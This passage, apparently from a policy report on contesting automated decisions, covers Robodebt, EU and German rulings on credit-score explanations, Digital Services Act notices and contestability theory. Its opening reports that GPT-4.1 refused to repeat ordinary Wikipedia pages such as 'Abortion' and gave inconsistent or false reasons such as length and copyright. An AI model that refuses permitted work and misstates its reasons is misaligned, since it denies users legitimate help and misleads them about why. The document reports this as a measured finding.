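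Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but rates on some topics changed sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, though OpenAI had announced no change of policy on the topic. Because these percentages were based on few pages (the rise on abortion came from two) and models can answer the same request differently each time, the researchers repeated some of the requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused the comparison page, "Skilled worker". The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they could only guess why.

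The models' stated reasons were also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals, including its refusal of a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. It sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

An agency that rents a model could therefore find that its decisions have changed although nobody there has edited the rules. The problem is older than language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites Pozzobon (2023), which showed that scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, varied significantly over time. A history of changes is complete only if the supplier has to report its own changes or the agency tests for them.

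### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler machine, and its central rule fits on one line. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later investigated how it worked. According to the overview of the inquiry's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared what recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment:

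$$\text{assumed income per fortnight} = \frac{\text{income the employer reported}}{\text{number of fortnights in the period}}$$

Suppose a woman earned A\$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. If her employer reported the whole year as her period of employment, the system averaged her earnings to A\$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. It then billed her for benefits she had received while earning nothing. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

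In 2014, government lawyers warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's own analysis that year found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. By January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, and the notices did not explain the calculation.

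Critics had nevertheless worked out the rule by December 2016, when a national welfare organisation wrote to the minister about the errors it caused. People with a debt could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, so the public could not see how often members rejected the rule. Several members cancelled debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and a decision of 8 March 2017 found the practice unlawful. The department complied with each order, didn't appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public.

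Other checks failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the government, but officials misled him about their legal advice, and ministers then cited his 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. A second case, Amato, ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income data could not establish a debt. The government gave up the practice that month.

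The Australian government later repaid A\$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off another A\$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A\$2.4 billion after a court approved a further class action settlement in June 2026.

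The people who won at the tribunal got everything an individual appeal can offer, including a correct ruling and a cancelled debt, but their victories didn't help anyone else. Publishing the decisions might not have stopped a government that was ignoring its own lawyers, but it would have given everyone who received a debt notice an argument that had already succeeded. Without that argument, appealing was hard, because few people could work out what the department had done from its documents.

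The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier welfare decisions that involve important points of law or policy. It also recommended that departments state on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government accepted these recommendations in full or in principle.

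### Public registers of algorithms

A register collects this information in one place, so people don't have to search each agency's website or know in advance that a system exists. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing what a tool does, who is responsible for it and how it affects decisions. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government, and only about 5% of them were in the register.

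Those counts are about two years old, and both registers may have grown since. But as long as a register is incomplete, someone who searches it and finds nothing can't tell whether the agency has no system or has failed to list it. An entry that describes a system's purpose but omits its rule would not have helped much against Robodebt either, because "Compares declared income with tax data" would have been true but would have left out the averaging.

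### Would published rules help people cheat?

Institutions often object that people will game any rule they can read. If the marketplace announced that it suspends sellers at 14 refunds, fraudsters would stop at 13. The objection is sound when a system relies on a signal that cheats can easily change and still cheat, such as the number of refunds or the delivery address.

This objection doesn't apply to many rules. If a platform bans counterfeit goods and sellers avoid suspension by not selling any, the rule has worked. Other rules use facts that people can't easily alter, such as the income an employer reports to the tax office. A recipient who knew about Robodebt's averaging could have responded by finding her old payslips, which would have made the department's decision more accurate. The objection also gives an institution no reason to hide that it uses AI, who supplies the system, or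 when it last changed the rules.

Large platforms already publish detailed rules. Majumdar and colleagues counted more than 26,000 words in Meta's moderation policy, about four-fifths of them on how to enforce it. Meta evidently thinks it can publish that much and still moderate.

The main reply to the objection is that an institution can keep a few signals secret and still publish much of how the system works. The marketplace could publish its definition of fraud, the kinds of evidence it uses, its threshold and its error rates, and show the exact signals only to independent experts. A fraudster who can't calculate his own score gains little from knowing that the threshold is 0.80. Secrecy may also protect less than institutions hope, because a professional fraudster can open ten accounts and see which ones stay open. An honest seller with only one account may not find out about a hidden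 signal until she has lost that account.

### Who may challenge the rule itself

If Ana appeals and wins, she gets her account back and has little reason to keep contesting the threshold. The marketplace has good reason to let her win if that keeps the threshold from being challenged. The department tried this with Masterton. A right to appeal decisions about oneself is therefore a poor way to test a rule, unless the people deciding appeals can also rule on the policy and publish their findings.

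Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that groups need ways to challenge decisions about AI. They say this requires that people can organise, that power is divided so decision-makers don't also control the challenges, and that the public has information from independent sources. Robodebt's critics were organised and the tribunal was independent, but its decisions were secret, so the critics couldn't use them.

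A court can declare a rule unlawful, as in Amato, but someone has to bring a case and resist a settlement. A class action is harder to end cheaply, because the institution has to settle with everyone affected. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim, but the Ombudsman's experience suggests that it needs the power to obtain documents and the will to doubt what officials tell it. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

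These routes are mostly open to people challenging a government. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies, where they find few established ways for groups to object. A sellers' association could ask the marketplace to raise its threshold, and could make a strong case if it had the error rates. But unless a law or the marketplace's own terms gave the association the right to a hearing, the marketplace could ignore it.

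## What the law requires a decision notice to say

A decision notice tells a person what an institution decided about them, on what grounds, and how to challenge the decision. If the marketplace publishes its rules, Ana can read how it treats sellers in general, but she needs a notice to learn which rule it applied to her and which facts it counted against her.

Several laws now govern what someone in her position can find out. The broadest in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. That phrase could mean anything from a one-line summary to the complete source code. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice partly settled its meaning in a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

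### The refused phone contract

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer, CK, because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain its assessment. The firm went to court and argued that its method was a trade secret. It had already given CK a score and told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

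In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the firm sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. So CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell CK. The expert said it had to disclose the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said CK should get a list of the scores the firm had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

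She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit, while the phone company had refused her based on a profile that rated her too unreliable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right to an explanation would be worthless if a firm could satisfy the law with an explanation that contradicted the facts.

It referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what an explanation must contain, whether the explanation must be good enough for the person to contest the decision, whether she must be able to verify the explanation, and what happens when the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

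The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest solely automated decisions (those in which no human meaningfully weighed the outcome), and they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and how.

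The words "actually applied" rule out describing another procedure that would have justified the same result. In this report's terms, the Court requires a faithful reason. It added that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the result the firm had given CK, the firm had to explain the difference.

But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it gave CK no way to test for herself whether an explanation is true. It pointed instead to her separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. She might use that right to prove that the firm had the wrong date of birth for her, but she would find it much harder to prove that the firm had misdescribed how it used the correct date.

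### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

Dun & Bradstreet could not have met its duty by sending CK the formula. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and that a complicated system doesn't excuse a firm from explaining it.

It is easy to see why with an invented formula for Ana's fraud score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.15r + 1.3a - 1.58)}}$$

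Here $r$ is the number of refunds in the last 30 days, and $a$ is 1 if the seller shares a delivery address with a banned account and 0 if not. With 14 refunds and the shared address, the formula gives 0.86, which is over the threshold of 0.80. This explanation is complete, but most sellers could not use it, and a real formula might have hundreds of terms. A seller who can do the arithmetic will find that the score falls to 0.63 without the shared address. The marketplace could simply have told Ana that it would not have suspended her without the address match to a banned account.

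That sentence is a counterfactual explanation, a method the Court mentioned with approval. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes this method as one that "could in particular be appropriate", so a firm may choose another.

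A firm that uses counterfactuals can also choose which ones to disclose. Under the same formula, Ana would have stayed just below the threshold with 11 refunds, even with the shared address. A marketplace that wanted to avoid an argument about the address could tell her only that. The statement would be true, but it would probably not satisfy the Court on its own, because it would not tell Ana that her address was among the data used.

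An expert working for CK could still learn more from the formula than from any plain-language summary, and could check the summary against it. The Court decided that an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, but not that firms may always withhold it.

### Who decides what stays secret

Austrian law favored Dun & Bradstreet because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests on both sides must be weighed in each case and a legislature cannot fix the result in advance.

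If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person affected by the decision may see. For example, if the marketplace thought that explaining the shared address to Ana would expose the banned seller, it could submit the material to the authority, but it could not decide on its own to leave the address out.

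This takes the decision away from the party with the most to gain from secrecy. It also partly makes up for what the Court did not give CK, because a judge who has both the formula and the explanation can compare them. But CK has to go to a judge or an authority first. More than five years passed between her first victory and the Court of Justice's ruling, and even then the case had to return to Vienna. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Few people would fight for years over a €10 phone contract, and a firm that knows this can claim secrecy often with little risk of being challenged.

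### Germany's SCHUFA decisions

The German credit bureau SCHUFA says it stores data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). Banks, landlords and phone companies use its scores. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on how much SCHUFA must explain.

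In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of the four claimants a letter listing the data it held on them and the scores it had sent to other companies in the past year, with a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, recent applications for credit, the amount of credit in use, the length of the person's credit history and sometimes their address. SCHUFA calculates a score by comparing someone with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The parties still disagree about how much each type of data counted.

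The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled for the claimants in 2025. The Federal Court overturned the parts of those rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA therefore won its appeals, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons are less favourable to it. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by saying that its method is a business secret.

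The condition that the score was decisive comes from an earlier ruling of the EU court, which held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A rejected customer can't see how the bank made its decision, so she would struggle to prove that it had relied on the score.

The Federal Court made it much easier for consumers to prove that a score led to a refusal. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the customer shortly afterwards, courts are to presume that the score was the reason. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) compares this rule to inferring lightning from thunder and considers it the progressive part of the decisions. According to Rijo, the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

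Hubrig objects that people get the full explanation only after the score has hurt them. Before applying for a flat, for example, a consumer has no right to a full explanation of how SCHUFA weighs her data. The judges even questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right to control one's own information into a way to limit damage afterwards.

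The court's reading of this part of the GDPR is defensible, because the Court of Justice tied the right to contesting a decision, and before the refusal there is no decision to contest. But Hubrig is right that someone who learns the weights only after losing a flat can't plan around them, and planning was one of the main reasons for explaining decisions. An institution could help people plan by publishing its rules, without sending everyone an individual explanation. SCHUFA has been moving towards this since spring 2026 with a new score built on twelve criteria, which it advertises as transparent, though vzbv's report describes complaints that people can't follow the new score either.

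In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the Regional Court of Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) required a more concrete kind of explanation. It ordered a credit bureau to state what a woman's scores would have been without each item of data, and to pay her €3,000 in damages. Such an explanation would have drawn Ana's attention to her address at once. The decision came before the Federal Court's and from a much lower court, so it is weak evidence of what German law now requires.

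If your score is lower because you live in a poor district, an explanation gives you nothing to correct. A ban on using address data would help you more than any notice could. Germany's new rule on scoring, which took effect on 20 November 2026, also limits how companies may score people. A draft of the rule would have banned the use of address data without exception. The industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised that draft in February for failing to give companies legal certainty.

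### Five other duties

The GDPR's right to an explanation is one of several that now overlap. They differ in what sets them off and in what the person learns:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
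| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts posts, payments or an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms | The facts, the use of automation, the rule and how it applies, and how to challenge the decision | February 2024 |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data | How the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
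| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An institution bases a seriously harmful decision on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| California's rules on automated decisions | A business uses technology in place of human judgement for a significant decision, such as a job or loan | The system's logic and how the business used its output | 1 January 2027 |
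| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | An automated system contributes to an adverse outcome | Still in draft | Still in draft |

Among the European duties, only Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the institution to send its full reasons without being asked. This suits people who don't know what to ask. CK and the SCHUFA claimants had to demand an explanation. Ana might not think to ask about her address, because she doesn't know it matters.

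If a bank employee seriously considers an application and then follows the computer's advice, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may lose the GDPR's right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive closes much of that gap for loans, because it applies whenever automated processing plays a part in the credit check. It also lets the borrower put her point of view to the lender and ask for a review. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025, but a committee of Germany's parliament was still reporting on its bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

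The start date of Article 86 of the AI Act is less certain. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is separate from those duties, in a chapter section on remedies, and its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But a person can use it only if the system that harmed her counts as high-risk. If the postponement also covers the rules for classifying systems, an institution could argue that no system counts yet. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for now a person with a claim under the GDPR would be safer relying on that.

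California's privacy regulator finished its rules in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, as Rijo's explainer notes. Businesses will then have to tell people before using an automated decision system on them, and explain the result to those who ask. Colorado's Department of Law published an interim draft of its rules on 6 October 2026 and has been collecting comments on it.

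### True explanations that help nobody

A company can comply with most of these laws without telling a person enough to dispute its decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026) summarises a comment on Colorado's draft in which Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raised this problem. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information". That may be true, but she doesn't know what to check. If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and that the job requires twelve, she can ask whether the records are right and whether the employer counted the right jobs.

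Thornhill also asks that notices explain separately what produced the system's output and why the institution acted on it. Ana might accept her score but still think it a poor reason to cut off her income before anyone has spoken to her.

The German standard for SCHUFA roughly requires a rating for each type of data and the weight of each rating. An explanation can include all this detail and still be nearly useless. Suppose the marketplace told Ana that her transaction data were high-risk and counted heavily, while her contact data were somewhat risky and counted moderately. She still wouldn't know that "contact data" meant an address she shared with a banned seller.

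Defenders of the law can answer that Ana also has a right to a copy of her personal data, so she can find the address there and combine it with the explanation. The Court of Justice relied on this separation of rights when it referred CK to a different right for checking her data. This helps people who know to make both requests and can match a list of records to a table of weights, but it helps Ana less because the copy may show her address without showing that it matched someone else's.

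The Court's reasoning offers a better answer to this criticism, because the Court held that the explanation exists so that people can contest the decision. An explanation that hides the one fact Ana would dispute doesn't serve that purpose, and she could argue that it breaks the law even if it is accurate. The criticism is stronger against how companies are likely to apply the GDPR than against the GDPR as the Court reads it. But Ana would have to take her argument to an authority or a court, and a person who doesn't know about the hidden fact has little reason to bring a complaint.

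Ana's score had so few inputs that cost is a poor excuse for a vague notice. The system used the 14 refunds and the matching address to calculate the score, so the marketplace could list them in the notice for almost nothing. Writing a specific notice is harder when a score combines hundreds of small signals, because a complete list would be as unreadable as the formula. The marketplace would then have to pick the signals that mattered most, and Ana would have to trust its choice.

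### The judgments nobody could find

A customs case from India shows that a reason is much easier to challenge when anyone can check it. On 11 August 2026 the Commissioner of Customs in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics, citing two judgments of India's Supreme Court. The company said it could not find either judgment in any law report or database. On 1 September it asked the customs office for copies, but received none. It then went to the Bombay High Court and argued that the Commissioner had used AI to produce the order without thinking independently.

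The customs authorities did not defend the order. Their lawyer proposed that the court quash it and send the case back, and on 30 October the court did so by consent. The court directed the company to appear before the Commissioner again on 5 November and gave the office eight weeks from that date to finish.

As Thornhill points out in Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), the court's order records the company's account without confirming it. The court did not say that it had searched for the judgments itself, and the customs office did not admit to using AI. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI in customs offices, but a good example of a checkable ground, meaning a stated reason that the person can test against something the institution doesn't control. Supreme Court judgments are public, so Quanta's lawyers could look for them without access to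 the Commissioner's files or software, whether a person or a machine had written the Commissioner's order.

Thornhill contrasts this with an imaginary customs order based on an unexplained risk score. The importer can't look up the score in a library, so it can only ask the customs office. That helps only if the office kept the data behind the score and somebody there has the authority to recalculate it.

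Most reasons are harder to check than a published judgment but easier to check than a secret score. Ana can compare the claim about 14 refunds with her own sales records. If she knows about the shared address, she can ask her landlord who lived there before her. She can't check whether the other account belonged to a fraudster, because only the marketplace has that file. An institution that wants people to catch its mistakes should state the checkable facts first and in detail, rather than lead with a score they must take on trust.

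Being able to check the grounds for a decision doesn't guarantee a good result. Quanta got a fresh decision from the same office, which may well rule against it again with real citations. The company had lawyers who could search the databases and take the case to the High Court. A small importer might have assumed that the Commissioner's citations were correct.

### Ana's notice, rewritten

Ana's original notice mentioned only a "suspicious refund pattern". Suppose that she lives in the EU, so that the Digital Services Act protects her. Article 17 of the Act covers restrictions an online service imposes because of content a user provided. Ana's listings are content, but the marketplace might object that her refunds and addresses are not. The new notice therefore assumes that the marketplace suspended her because it considered her listings to be fraudulent offers.

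Article 17 sets out what the notice must contain:

| What Article 17 requires | What Ana's new notice tells her |
|---|---|
| The restriction, and where relevant its area and duration | We have suspended your seller account in every country since 9 November 2026. The suspension has no end date. |
| The facts relied on, and where relevant whether the case began with a report or the service's own investigation | You issued 14 refunds between 10 October and 8 November. Your delivery address is the same as that of an account we banned for fraud in June. We found this in our own checks. Nobody reported you. |
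| Any use of automation | An automated system found these facts, gave your account a fraud score of 0.86 and suspended it. It suspends every account that scores 0.80 or more. No employee looked at your case first. |
| The legal ground, if the content is allegedly illegal | We have not decided that you broke the law. |
| The contractual ground, and why the content breaches it | Section 7 of our seller terms bans fraudulent listings. We suspect yours because fraudsters often issue many refunds, and banned sellers often open new accounts at the same address. |
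| How to challenge the decision | You can complain to us free of charge until 9 May 2027. A trained employee will decide your complaint. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court. |

The second row matters most to Ana. Article 17 requires the notice to state the facts the marketplace relied on, so it can't mention the refunds and leave out the address. The original notice broke this requirement and also didn't mention the automation, the contract term or any way to complain. The new notice doesn't name the banned seller, because Ana can dispute the match without knowing who that person is.

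Article 17 doesn't mention scores or thresholds, so a marketplace might leave out the two numbers in the third row and still comply. But it requires the notice to be as precise as reasonably possible, and clear enough for the person to use her options for redress. Ana could rely on that to demand the numbers, or ask for them under the GDPR if the suspension affects her seriously enough.

The deadline in the last row comes from another article of the same law, which gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. That article also requires qualified staff to supervise complaint handling and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Small platforms are exempt from it, but they must still give reasons under Article 17.

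The marketplace could add two useful lines that Article 17 does not expressly require. One is the counterfactual: "With the same refunds and no shared address, your score would have been 0.63, and we would not have suspended you." The other is a description of evidence that would help: "If you moved to this address recently, send us your lease." Ana would have spent her appeal explaining her refunds if she had seen only the original notice. After reading these lines, she would know to start with the address, and one document might be enough to show that the match was a coincidence.

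She still couldn't check whether the system had worked as the new notice described. If the marketplace had also used her surname or her bank without saying so, the notice would look the same.

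## What information lets a person overturn a decision

Ana's rewritten notice lists the facts that counted against her. To get her account back, she also needs evidence that suspending her was a mistake, and even an accurate explanation may not contain any.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes of explanations. Justification concerns whether an institution should use a system at all. Experts test the system as a whole, and the institution has to show that the system is reliable and fair. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time, given on the assumption that the present decision was right. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke a decision it has already made.

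Suppose the marketplace tells Ana, "With 6 refunds you would have passed." This is true under the invented formula for her score, because 6 refunds and the shared address give 0.65, below the threshold of 0.80. It is useful advice for avoiding another suspension, but an honest seller and a fraudster with the same file would receive the same sentence, so Ana can't tell from it whether the marketplace was wrong about her.

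Evidence can be strong enough to make an institution review a decision but too weak to make it reverse it. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence of a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review. Ana will eventually need evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, or she will get a review and stay suspended.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines exactly when a decision is wrong, judged by the institution's own aims. The definitions therefore don't cover the objection that those aims are bad.

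The marketplace wants to suspend fraudsters and nobody else. Let $y^{(i)}$ be 1 if seller $i$ is a fraudster and 0 if not, and let a decision of 1 mean suspension. The normatively correct decision simply matches the truth:

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$$

The marketplace can't observe $y^{(i)}$. It can observe features $x$, such as refunds and addresses, and some true proportion $p(x)$ of sellers with those features are fraudsters. It also has to choose a threshold $\tau$, which sets how much risk of a mistake it accepts. The epistemically correct decision is the best one it could make from the features, given that threshold:

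$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the marketplace doesn't know $p$ either. It uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$, and the data in its file, $\tilde{x}$, may differ from the seller's true features. The actual decision is therefore:

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

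Freiesleben and colleagues build four levels of contestability on these definitions, here from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision misjudges the person | $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d^*(i)$ |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true features call for a different decision | $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$ |
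| Somewhere contestable | The model would decide wrongly for someone with similar data | $\hat{d}(z) \neq d(z)$ for some $z$ near $\tilde{x}$ |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for someone with similar data | $\hat{p}(z) \neq p(z)$ for some $z$ near $\tilde{x}$ |

Only the top two levels give the institution a reason to reverse the decision. Almost every model makes a mistake somewhere, so finding one in a case similar to Ana's is little evidence that the decision in her case was wrong.

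A decision can be wrong about a person even when the decision-maker applied its standard correctly. If Ana's data are correct and her score is calibrated, the marketplace has applied its standard properly to every seller like her, and has still misjudged the 14 in 100 who are honest. Conversely, a real fraudster could have an epistemic case for reversal if the marketplace recorded her address incorrectly.

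### Why common explanations find errors only nearby

Several methods explain a model without looking inside it, by changing its inputs and observing the output. Many legal scholars and philosophers hoped that such explanations would help people contest decisions by exposing behaviour that makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found that even if a person is right about what makes sense, she can prove only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, not that it made one in her case.

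Researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused one applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. This is odd because the two applications are almost identical and the model would approve the larger loan. It proves only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and perhaps the model should have refused both. The tree classified 68% of the applicants in the test data correctly. Since 70% of applicants in the dataset were good risks, approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

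An invented lender from the same paper makes the logic easier to follow. A single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and equals the true probability that she will repay, so $p(x) = x$. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model rises too fast and then falls:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{if } x \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The model therefore approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. In this example, "near" means within 0.1.

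A model refuses an applicant at 0.20. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her at 0.26, where its estimate is 0.52. She objects that people so alike should get the same decision. This intuition about continuity is correct here and exposes an error, but the error is approving applicants at 0.26. The lender should refuse applicants at both values, so it was right to refuse her.

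LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small random changes to a person's data, records the model's outputs, and fits a straight-line formula to them. The formula gives each feature a weight, whose sign shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the output near that person. For an applicant whose true chance of repaying, $x$, is 0.60, LIME gives $x$ a weight of −2, which means the model's estimate falls as her true chance rises. This conflicts with the correct intuition that a better risk should never get a lower estimate (monotonicity). But the model estimates her chance at 0.80, and both 0.80 and 0.60 lead to approval. The estimated and true chances also both lead to approval for everyone whose $x$ is within 0.1 of hers, so LIME has revealed wrong probabilities but no wrong decisions.

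Even that conclusion requires LIME's line to fit the model closely. If $g$ is the line, $\pi$ the randomly altered data and $w_k$ the weight with the wrong sign, Freiesleben and colleagues require that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g(\pi) - \hat{p}(\pi))^2\right] < \mathrm{Var}(w_k \pi_k)$$

If the model's probabilities were right nearby, they would never fall as the feature rises. Among curves that never fall, the closest to a falling line is a flat one, whose average squared gap from the line equals the line's variance. If the model's average squared gap from the line is smaller than that, some of its probabilities must be wrong. This proof also assumes that LIME alters the features independently of one another.

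Anchors, the third method, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for people with similar data. For an applicant at 0.55, the rule could be that the model approves anyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose someone correctly believes that a value below 0.5 is enough reason to refuse a loan. By comparing that belief with the model's rule, they can see that the model wrongly approves applicants such as one at 0.49, but that its decision at 0.55 is right.

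This example works only because the applicant at 0.55 doesn't meet the condition for refusal herself. If a rule is sufficient and covers the person, the rule alone proves that a contrary decision is wrong, and the Anchor adds nothing. But rules with no exceptions are hard to find. For example, a high salary isn't a sufficient reason to approve a loan if the applicant has large debts.

These methods can still help a person get a decision reviewed. Someone who learns that asking for more money would have got her the loan has a good reason to demand a review, and under Huang and Grote's lower standard that may be enough. But to win the review, she needs evidence about her own case.

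### A wrong fact in the file

Suppose the marketplace recorded Ana's flat as number 2 when she lives at number 12, and the banned seller lived at number 2. Correcting the record removes the match and lowers her score to 0.63. The marketplace would not have suspended her on the correct facts, so it should reverse the decision.

Evidence that a decision used incorrect data is the simplest of the three kinds that, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, warrant reversal. They prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is right, the person shows that her true data are $x$ and not $\tilde{x}$, and $\hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x})$. The marketplace could escape this conclusion only by arguing that its own model is unreliable, which would not help it defend the suspension.

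Correcting the error has to change the outcome. If Ana proved that she had issued 13 refunds instead of 14, her score would fall only to 0.84, and she would stay suspended. She can't tell in advance which corrections matter unless she knows the formula or can try out different values.

A counterfactual explanation is a poor way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her file lists the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have got her the mortgage, she might notice that hers was already below it. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that larger savings would have got her the mortgage, which wouldn't reveal the error. Showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct would be cheaper and more reliable.

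### Ten models that disagree

Even if all of Ana's data is correct, the model might be one of several that the marketplace could equally well have used. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the group of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

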